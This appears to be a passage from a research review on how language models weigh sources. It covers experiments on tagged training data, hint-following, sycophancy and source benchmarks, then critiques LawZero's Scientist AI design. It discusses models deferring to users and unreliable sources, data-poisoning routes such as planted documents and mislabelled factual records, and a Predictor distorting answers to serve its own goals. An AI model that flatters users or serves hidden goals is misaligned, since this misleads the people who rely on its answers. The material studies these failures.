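In a second stage, the model trained on correct definitions of new aliases, with no questions and answers to check them against. It then answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The effect was small, but the tags differed only in how reliable they had been in the first stage. The effect became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with model size. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets such results as the model using its training data to infer how reliable a source is.

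Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how often each tag marked a true definition. When both tags were right half the time, the model ignored them and absorbed whichever definitions fitted the answers in its training data. When one tag was right 95% of the time and the other 5%, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one, even though the training answers contradicted the false definitions.

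The model does not seem to store which source each claim came from. When it answered questions about an alias, simple probes of its internal activity could not detect which tag had introduced that alias, except when the alias came before the tag in the definition. The first stage had probably changed how strongly each new definition affected the weights. If a trusted source later turned out to be dishonest, a learner that had stored the source of each claim could revise all the claims from that source, but this model apparently could not.

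These were toy data. Slocum and colleagues were partly testing the same idea when they taught models a false baking temperature, and the reputation of the institutions in their documents hardly mattered. One possible reason is that the tag in the toy data was the only clue to which new definitions to believe, whereas an institution's name is a small detail in a long document that keeps repeating the false fact.

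### Web addresses in pretraining

Developers could supply the missing labels, since many corpora record where each page came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, above every document for the first 90% of pretraining. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. On average over ten tests, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well as an ordinary one trained on 240 billion. Addresses in prompts also affected the model's performance. On one set of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% after the address of a trivia site and 53.6% after that of the forum 4chan.

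Random strings worked as well as real addresses, so the labels helped by showing which documents belonged together, not by letting the model recognise the names. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, but also that it may just organise the corpus better without learning which sources are good. Their tests don't show which explanation is right. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common human misconceptions, the labels raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5, but training an ordinary model on more data, or on better-selected data, raised it to 37.8.

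Training with labels can also make a model worse at recognising a source when the labels are absent. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated text from 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five two-way choices between sets of rules. They labelled half of the training sequences with some or all of these choices, then tested the models without labels. Given the first five symbols of a sequence, a model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time, while one trained with all five labels never did. Given 25 symbols, the two did about equally well, and models trained with one or three labels did better than either, at about 88%.

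The labels apparently kept the model from learning to infer the grammar from a short sample. Many questions to a chatbot are also short and unlabelled, so labelled pretraining might help with long documents and hurt with short questions. Nobody has shown this for real sources, and five words of ordinary language may reveal more about their source than five symbols of an artificial grammar.

### Advice from a dog

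Prompts often name the source of a claim, so researchers can compare a model's response with the one Bayes' rule prescribes. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested three small reasoning models with 2 to 3 billion parameters: Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B. They asked each model 800 four-choice questions, with and without a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (C)". Some hints came from "my friend" or "my dog" instead, and the suggested answer could be right or wrong. They sampled hundreds of answers to each question to measure how much the hint changed the probability that the model chose the suggested answer.

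On average, the change had the form that Bayes' rule requires. A source of fixed reliability should add the same amount to the log-odds of its answer whatever the learner believed before, and should leave the relative probabilities of the other answers unchanged. Both predictions were approximately correct, the first for answers that started with a probability between 10% and 90%. The dog's hint added about 2.4 nats to the log-odds of its answer in Qwen and 2.1 in Gemma, multiplying the odds by about 11 and 8 respectively. In Qwen, this would raise an answer's probability from 10% to 55%.

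The size of the change is harder to defend. If a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random, its hint should multiply the odds of the answer it suggests by 3r ÷ (1 − r). A factor of 11 is appropriate for a source that is right 79% of the time, and Gemma's factor of 8 for one that is right 73% of the time. The friend had about the same influence as the dog. In one piece of written reasoning, SmolLM3 concluded that the user was probably not an expert but that their dog was. The professor's hints changed Qwen's odds by an amount appropriate for a source that is right 94% of the time, and Gemma's by an amount appropriate for one that is right 91% of the time.

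Following a hint attributed to a dog could be reasonable, because a user who reports what a dog thinks may be giving their own opinion. Guo and colleagues ruled this out in a second experiment, which attributed the hint to an independent predictor and stated how often that predictor was right. The table gives the average change in the log-odds of the suggested answer, in nats.

| Stated accuracy | Bayes' rule | Qwen | Gemma |
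|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | falls without limit | +2.0 | +1.7 |
| 5% | −1.8 | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| 25% (chance) | 0 | +2.7 | +1.6 |
| 50% | +1.1 | +2.9 | +1.6 |
| 75% | +2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| 95% | +4.0 | +4.0 | +1.9 |
| 100% | rises without limit | +4.4 | +2.1 |

If a predictor is never right, any answer it chooses must be wrong. Yet when the models were told that such a predictor had chosen an answer, they chose that answer more often. The rate rose from 49% in both models to 79% in Qwen and 73% in Gemma. When the stated accuracy is 95%, Qwen adjusts by almost exactly the right amount, but mainly because it treats every source as fairly good. As the stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the correct change in log-odds rises by 5.9 nats, while Qwen's rises by 1.5 and Gemma's by 0.4.

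The models can move away from an answer when told it is wrong. When the professor said that the answer was *not* C, the log-odds of C fell by 3.1 nats in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But the models failed to draw conclusions about a claim from facts about its source. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the hinted answer's log-odds by 0.44 nats in both models. When the hint was in a retrieved web page, a warning not to rely on that page reduced the effect by one to two nats, but at least one nat remained.

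Training that rewards a model for agreeing could produce this pattern. Guo and colleagues trained a small transformer on artificial questions with one informative and one uninformative source, then rewarded it equally for following either. The uninformative source gained substantial influence. This shows the explanation is possible, but the researchers do not claim to have found the cause in the three language models.

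### Misjudging a source and ignoring one's own judgement

Outside such experiments, prompts rarely state how accurate a source is. The model has to estimate this and then act on its estimate, and it can fail at either step. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) measured the two failures separately in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, which introduces the Learn2Discern benchmark. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told the models what figure a particular news site had given, and recorded how far each answer moved. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in how reliable experts rate them.

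A site's reliability made almost no difference to how far its claims moved the model. When two sites made the same claim, the more reliable one moved the model further in 51–52% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Popularity had about twice as much influence, but its effect was also very small.

Ashkinaze and colleagues then told the models to rate each site before reconsidering their answers. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the expert ratings, so they judged sources only moderately well. The size of their updates correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, so they also partly failed to use the judgements they had just made. Even an ideal learner would not reach a correlation of 1, because the size of its updates would also depend on how sure it was at first and how far the claim was from its first answer. But the models did this well only after being told to think about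 the source, so they probably rely less on their judgement of sources in ordinary use.

Models seem better at recognising clearly bad outlets. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), three models agreed with NewsGuard on 85–97% of the outlets it rates unreliable. But when they made mistakes, they tended to misclassify right-leaning outlets as unreliable, and centrist and left-leaning ones as reliable. A learner that weighted reports by the models' ratings would add its own systematic bias.

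*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) also found a gap between how models judge sources and how they use them. Ahdritz and Kleiman invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, and generated documents about them in styles ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to 4chan and a fan fiction site. All the models could identify the more reliable sources. But when the only relevant document was a piece of fan fiction or an unsigned conspiratorial text, most models repeated its figures almost every time, despite an instruction to ignore untrustworthy sources and admit ignorance. Every model had an error rate above 35% on this task. The models did much better when a good source contradicted the bad one.

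If a short story gives an invented agency a budget of $9.5 billion and nothing else mentions the agency, $9.5 billion may well be the best available guess, so this result is less damning than it looks. The model's mistake was to state the figure as a fact. A calibrated model would have given it a low probability and declined to answer, as instructed.

### How far a good record extends

In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models a log of 20 weekly river forecasts by each of two villagers, one of whom had been right 18 times and the other 10. The models rated a new forecast 16 to 41 percentage points more likely to be right when it came from the better forecaster. The difference should be 36 points for a Bayesian learner that treats both outcomes as equally likely beforehand and adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came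 closest, with a difference of 38 points.

Five of the six models also trusted the better forecaster more, by 18 to 30 points, about the natural causes of local events, such as whether a recurring fever came from goat pens. For explanations involving spirits, the difference was never more than 6 points. A low prior accounts for only part of this. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the spirit explanations a probability of about 4% when nobody endorsed them. If the forecasting record had carried over in full, the better forecaster's word would have raised this to about 20%, but it had almost no effect. Even when the story took place in a village where spirits exist, four of the five models gave the record much more weight on natural causes than on spiritual ones.

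Skill at predicting river levels is poor evidence of knowledge about ghosts, so the models were right not to treat it as such. It is not obviously good evidence of knowledge about fevers either, but the models used it as evidence there. A source could exploit this by making accurate claims about easy subjects to earn trust, then lying about a harder one.

### Larger models and reasoning

The best evidence that reasoning improves calibration comes from *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026). The models had to estimate the average of a process from one, two or four numbers it had produced and a statement of roughly where the average lay. The statement was as precise as 36 further numbers, but the prompt gave it a 10% chance of being wrong. An exact Bayesian relies on the statement less if the numbers disagree with it. Given the 10% chance of error,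 the statement is worth about 5 extra numbers to an exact Bayesian, but only 0.3 to a learner that keeps giving it a 90% chance of being right whatever the numbers show.

With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 got the full benefit of 5, and Claude Haiku 5.5 got about two thirds of it. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 got a benefit of about 1. Current models can therefore weigh a source and its claim together almost exactly, at least when the prompt gives them all the probabilities.

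Reasoning alone does not ensure that a model weighs its sources well. The three models that trusted the dog all reasoned before they answered. In Learn2Discern, telling models to think step by step helped them distinguish accurate claims from inaccurate ones, but not reliable sources from unreliable ones. In the SMeL Test, however, reasoning models did much better than the others, apparently because they wrote down their opinion of each source and could then refer to it.

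Model size helps less consistently. Larger models in the same family did not reliably beat smaller ones on the SMeL Test, and in Learn2Discern larger and newer models were no more sensitive to a source's reliability. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model judge claims, but that judging sources takes specific knowledge that training may not provide. The newest model they tested was GPT-5, so their findings may no longer hold for the best models.

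Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested more recent models in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took questions the models had answered correctly and added a claim that a wrong answer was right. Like the small models, these switched to the wrong answer more often when the source was described as more accurate. When a user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's. But a user's statement that a lookup tool had returned an answer swayed most of the models almost as much as the tool's actual output, even though anyone can make such a statement.

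A model that resists bad sources may also resist good ones. In a test where half of the suggestions would have corrected a mistake, Opus 5 accepted 21% of suggestions from users and 27% of those from credible sources, while Sonnet 5 accepted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 may have been surer of its first answers. But when Shapira and colleagues added instructions not to defer to the user, the same models also accepted fewer suggestions from credible sources, which the instructions did not mention. A difference in confidence between models cannot explain that drop.

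Deferring to users and accepting corrections from other sources seem to depend partly on the same weights. In two smaller open models, Shapira and colleagues found the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to deference to users, and set them to zero. The models deferred to users less and kept most of their other abilities, but they also became less willing to accept corrections from experts, reference works and tools.

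## Training on records of who said what: the Scientist AI design

If language models learn to weigh their sources at all, they do so as a by-product of predicting text. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his nonprofit, LawZero, propose a design called the Scientist AI, whose training data would distinguish each claim from its source. Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

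The central component is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and some context and gives the probability that the statement is true. It is trained to match the posterior that an exact Bayesian would reach from the same data. Training may reward it only for matching that posterior, never for what happens after somebody uses its answers. In their 2026 paper on the Predictor, Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for the data and the training, but they do not provide a finished algorithm for producing the data.

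### One sentence through the pipeline

The first stage, epistemic contextualisation, turns all source material into two kinds of record. A factual observation is a directly measured value, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven statement. A communication act is a record that a named source said something, with the venue and date. The pipeline must classify material as a communication act by default, so nearly all ordinary text ends up in that category.

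The paper's example is the sentence in the Flat Earth Society's FAQ about the Earth accelerating upward. It should pass through the system as follows.

1. Record. The pipeline writes down that the FAQ stated this in 2025. All that follows from the record is that somebody made the claim.
2. Explain. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that might account for the record. One of them is compulsory, namely the claim itself, that the Earth is accelerating upward. It enters as a latent variable, meaning something the learner cannot observe and has to infer. The Explainer can add others, such as that the society's members believe the Earth is flat and need a reason why things fall.
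3. Score. The Predictor gives a probability to each proposed statement, and training adjusts these probabilities to fit this record and all the others. Committed flat-Earthers would write the sentence whether or not it was true, so the record hardly supports it, while measurements of gravity count against it.
4. Ask. A user can now ask two different questions. "The Earth is accelerating upward" should get a probability near zero, and "the FAQ says that the Earth is accelerating upward" should get one near 100%.

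Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that an ordinary language model can answer only the second type of question, about what a person would say. The compulsory latent variable is meant to teach the Predictor to answer the first type, about what is true. The corpus contains hardly any factual records outside mathematics and the sciences, so without this variable the Predictor would get almost no practice at estimating whether a claim about history or politics is true.

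### What the labels remove and what they leave

Treating an assertion as a fact is a serious mistake for a Bayesian learner. Conditioning on "X is true" gives zero probability to every theory on which X is false, and no later evidence can raise that probability. If the learner instead conditions on "this source said X", it multiplies the odds of X by a likelihood ratio that depends on what it believes about the source. The ratio can be large, close to 1 or below 1.

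In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) consider an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". They argue that, on contextualised data, each repetition would only improve the system's understanding of the people who say it. That is plausible for the shape of the Earth because the learner has plenty of other evidence about it, but it does not follow just from labelling who said what.

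Suppose a learner starts at even odds on X, and ten sources all assert it. Then an independent measurement that is right 99% of the time indicates that X is false, and a second such measurement gives the same result. The table gives the probability of X for three ways of treating the ten reports. In the last row, the learner allows a 1% chance that all ten sources belong to a campaign that would assert X whether or not X was true.

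| Treatment of the ten reports | After the reports | After one contrary measurement | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Communication acts by independent sources that are right 80% of the time | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99% |
| Communication acts, with a 1% chance of a campaign | 92% | 10.5% | 0.1% |

A learner that treats the sources as independent almost ignores the measurements, even though it has labelled every record correctly. The learner in the last row avoids this because it considers the hypothesis that the sources are part of a campaign. Its probability for a campaign rises from 1% to 16% when all ten sources agree, and to 90% when the first measurement contradicts them.

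The distrust carries over to other subjects. Suppose the same ten sources unanimously assert another claim, Y, which the campaign would also promote. If the sources were strangers, their reports would multiply the odds of Y by about 12. After the measurement of X, the reports multiply those odds by only 1.01. A learner can make this adjustment only if it knows which claims came from which sources, and the language model that Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained on tagged definitions apparently did not. Contextualised records would at least supply that information.

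The Predictor would not seek out the measurement. Fornasiere and colleagues write that if two theories fit the past data equally well, the system averages over both and has no drive to find out which is right. People can still use its probabilities to decide what to measure, as Bengio points out in the interview. In the example, after ten reports and no measurements, an eleventh report would provide on average 0.022 bits of information about X, while the measurement would provide 0.35 bits, about sixteen times as much.

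### What has to be true of the prior and the data

The design needs realizability, which Bengio and colleagues impose as Requirement 3.11: at least one causal model with a nonzero prior must be correct. They support this assumption by allowing models of any length, written in natural language, mathematics and computer code. Contextualisation makes the assumption much more plausible than it is for a learner that reads text as fact, since a corpus full of lies is still an accurate record of who said what. The models also cover how the data were collected. Each observation includes a variable indicating which statement someone selected, so the learner can in principle infer that an archive includes reports of plane crashes but omits safe landings.

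In practice, the Predictor will reason explicitly only about the explanations that the Explainer proposes. These must include "X is true", but they need not include "these ten sources belong to one campaign". If they never do, the system may behave like the learner that treats the ten sources as independent. Training ought to favour an Explainer that proposes campaigns, because a campaign better explains the sources' agreement, but nobody has yet shown that it would.

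Requirement 3.16 is that the data be informative. As the number of records n grows, the data must come to reveal as much about how the world works as observing everything observable would. In symbols, I(Dₙ; W) must approach I(O; W), where Dₙ is the data, W is the causal model, O is everything that could be observed, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

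This is a strong assumption for a corpus made up mostly of testimony. If a campaign imitates honest disagreement, reports alone can never expose it. When the two accounts also differ in something instruments could detect, the requirement amounts to assuming that somebody will eventually measure it and that the result will enter the data. The requirement also concerns causal models rather than individual facts, so it can hold even if the year a bridge opened stays uncertain forever. Finally, it describes the limit of infinite data, whereas any actual Predictor learns from a finite corpus.

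The prior has to be neutral, by which Bengio and colleagues mean broad and concerned only with how well a theory explains the data, such as a prior that favours short descriptions. A prior can be neutral in this sense and still be wrong about how often people lie. In the worked case, the result depended mostly on the 1% prior probability of a campaign, and no general principle about description length supplies that figure.

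The last condition is that nobody selected the data to make the resulting posterior cause a particular effect. Bengio and colleagues leave such attacks out of their analysis and think they would be difficult, especially against contextualised data. Their optimism is reasonable if the attacker wants the deployed system to cause a specific disaster. But an attacker who wants the system to believe one false claim about an obscure subject needs far less control over the corpus, and the Pravda network has shown how cheaply someone can publish millions of articles. Bengio and colleagues say in their conclusion that contextualisation partly mitigates data poisoning but does not rule out attacks that systematically affect the training distribution or the pipeline.

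### Safety relative to the posterior

The paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The system around the Predictor withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of a specified harm too much. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, even with this safeguard, deploying it would raise the odds of that harm beyond a chosen limit. At every step of training,

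probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small. They expect C to stay modest because the training signal does not reward harm, and R to be small because a serious harm requires many mistakes that fit together, which random networks almost never make. For example, they imagine a harm that requires a mental-health chatbot's monitor to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If the misjudgements were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem does not assume independence.

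A biased corpus can produce coordinated mistakes without penalty. One false belief in the posterior about what harms vulnerable people can corrupt all 10,000 judgements that depend on it. This is not a failure under the theorem, which uses the posterior's own probabilities to define which Predictors are dangerous. Suppose a drug causes serious harm to 10% of patients, but its manufacturer has suppressed the reports, so the posterior puts the risk at 0.1%. A Predictor that answers 0.1% matches its target exactly.

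Bengio and colleagues write that safety is relative to the posterior, not to the truth, and that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards. They also exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. The theorem instead addresses the danger that the Predictor might acquire goals of its own and distort its answers to serve them. The earlier bounds on a Bayesian guardrail do concern the true probability of harm, but they require the true theory to have a known minimum prior and the learner to compute its posterior exactly.

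### When the bulk of the data shares the error

Bengio and colleagues expect the flat-Earth claim to get a negligible probability because it is "incoherent with the bulk of the data". In the interview, Bengio says the better explanation is that a group of people hold false beliefs for psychological and cultural reasons, which is consistent with everything else the system has learned about the planet.

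The shape of the Earth is an easy case, because it affects navigation, time zones, satellites and eclipses, and only a small group denies that the Earth is round. The human chromosome number is harder, because for decades nearly all the literature wrongly gave it as 48. The arithmetic in the worked case stays the same if the learner considers a habit of publishing only the expected count instead of a campaign. The system could recover from the error only if it considered that habit possible and had a good count from somebody who was not looking for 48.

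Coherence among documents can even make a shared error harder to correct. Once people accept a false claim X, they write textbooks, calculations and further papers that assume it. Suppose seven such documents are each twice as probable if X is true as if it is false, and the learner treats them as independent. Together they multiply the odds of X by 128, enough to outweigh a contrary measurement that is right 99% of the time. A learner that traced all seven back to the original claim would give them almost no weight. So the system has to reconstruct who relied on whom, and a record of source, venue and date gives only part of that history.

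Bengio told 80,000 Hours that current language models reproduce biases that most people share, and that a Scientist AI would not fall for them "as easily". The second claim is believable where the corpus also contains evidence about the bias, as it does for many forms of prejudice, but much less so for a mistake that nobody has noticed.

A simpler problem arises when few documents cover a subject, because a falsehood then has little to contradict. Suppose four planted documents are the only ones that mention a claim. A learner that starts at even odds and assigns a 1% chance to a deception campaign will multiply the odds by about 36 and believe the claim with 97% confidence. The learner has labelled every document correctly and allowed for deception, and its only mistake is underestimating how common deception is on this subject.

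Krestnikov writes that the objective of ordinary language-model training "carries no prior toward truth". The Scientist AI's objective at least contains a variable for the truth of each claim, but that variable's value still depends on the data and on the prior for deception.

### Who decides what counts as a fact

The examples of factual observations are broader than the definition. The paper illustrates factual syntax with "The Earth orbits the Sun", which is neither a direct measurement nor a proof. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among its factual statements. Both statements are true, but a pipeline that labeled well-established conclusions as facts in 1500 would have given that label to the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth, and the learner could never have revised it.

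Elsewhere the paper is stricter and treats scientific theories that people communicate as communication acts, so that the system does not have to accept the current consensus. Bengio's conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* treats even the claims in a scientific paper this way. The examples should follow the stricter rule because it is safer.

Factual records serve two purposes, and a strict pipeline makes the second harder to achieve. First, they teach the Predictor the syntax in which people will later ask it what is true. Bengio considers this the main reason for having them, and told 80,000 Hours that machine-checked proofs and program outputs would work. Second, they act as anchors against which the learner can judge its sources. A proof about prime numbers can teach the syntax, but it doesn't help the learner work out when a bridge opened or which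 newspapers print lies. A strict pipeline will therefore have very few anchors on the questions where campaigns are most common.

A philosophical form of the objection is that some claims, such as moral ones, may be neither true nor false. Bengio and colleagues reply that "this person said that torture is wrong" is true or false whatever one thinks about ethics, so the pipeline can record it without labeling the moral claim itself true or false. They add that the system is not guaranteed to converge on moral truth.

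### Wrong labels

Bengio is confident that a small percentage of wrong labels will make little difference. That may well be true of random errors in a trained network, but the mathematical model assumes that every recorded observation is true, so an exact Bayesian that conditioned on a false statement written in factual syntax would be certain of it. A safer learner would allow for wrong labels. If it assumed that one factual record in a thousand was wrong, each factual record would multiply the odds of its claim by about 999, roughly as much as five independent reports from sources that are right 80% of the time. That evidence is limited, but it would still give an attacker good reason to try to get one document into the factual category instead of planting dozens of ordinary ones.

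The label on a communication act can be wrong too. If a campaign publishes an article under a respected scientist's name, the record that this scientist made the claim is false, and the claim gains credibility from the scientist's reputation. Recording only that a certain website displayed the text under that name would be more cautious. In the talk, Bengio said that developers must secure the pipeline and check that a text comes from its supposed source page. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking data quality and abstaining more often where labels are doubtful, which both help most with errors that look suspicious.

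### Whether "true" keeps its meaning

Even if all the labels are right, the Predictor has to extend factual syntax from proofs and measurements to subjects where its training data contains only communication acts. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, said he could imagine this working well or failing completely. Bengio answered that if it failed, the system would probably be underconfident, giving probabilities far from 0 and 1, which would be fairly harmless.

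Worse, the Predictor might come to treat "X is true" as meaning "informed people generally say X". When an audience member at the talk asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named this kind of drift in what the latent variables mean. He has arguments against this happening but could not rule it out.

The main argument again appeals to simplicity. The same words describe both the latent variable and the content of people's claims, so a hidden second meaning would take extra bits to encode. But "what informed people say" is a fairly ordinary meaning. It is also consistent across paraphrases and translations, and where people share an error, it predicts their statements better than the truth does. Bengio and colleagues call their assumptions about meaning premises that developers should test, for example by comparing the system's answers to factual and communication-act versions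 of the same claim.

The most informative tests would use questions on which a computation shows that common opinion is wrong. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle, many people insist that switching doors makes no difference, but a short simulation shows that it doubles the chance of winning. If the Predictor has seen the arguments but not the simulation, its answer in factual syntax shows whether it has learned to report the truth or the majority view. A good result on such puzzles would not show how accurate its answers are on history or politics.

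Drift in meaning is part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Friedl and colleagues studied. The proposal tries to address it by using sentences as latent variables, so that people can ask about them directly. The Explainer also has to state the considerations behind a prediction, and training penalises explanations whose probabilities don't support the conclusion. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs the network cannot put into words might remain hidden.

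They offer a weaker guarantee instead, which they call epistemic caution. With enough computation, the Predictor should almost never be confident when the posterior is not. At one setting, for example, the Predictor fails if it gives a statement more than 95% probability when the posterior gives it less than 90%. Bengio said in the talk that the system may leave out something it has learned, but that people can trust its confident statements. This claim needs qualifying for a biased corpus, because if the posterior gives 99% probability to a campaign's falsehood, the guarantee allows the Predictor to be confident in it too.

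### Critics and experiments

Public criticism has mostly concerned other parts of the plan. Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice as in theory, and fear it will arrive too late because frontier models are improving quickly and cost a great deal to match. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects among other things that the consequences of the proposal's success have not been thought through.

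The worry about timing is serious. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the mathematical guarantees require training a model from scratch, and that LawZero could not afford to do this at the scale of the leading companies. LawZero hopes smaller demonstrations will persuade companies, governments or philanthropists. In one, it would train models with fewer than ten billion weights on contextualised data and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same text. In another, it would fine-tune a larger existing model and measure whether the model becomes more honest without losing ability. LawZero has already found a problem with the second plan. Most open models do worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything, probably because their developers fitted them too closely to those benchmarks.

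These were still plans when Bengio described them. The 2026 paper contains no experiments on the pipeline and leaves the validation of contextualisation to future work. The closest existing evidence is discouraging. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that its contents were false, and ordinary training still made a language model treat most of the claims as true. The Scientist AI might well do better, because it would have a different objective and separate variables for a claim and its truth. A direct test would be to run the same false documents through the pipeline, train one model on the records and another on the raw text, and ask both what temperature to bake a cake at.
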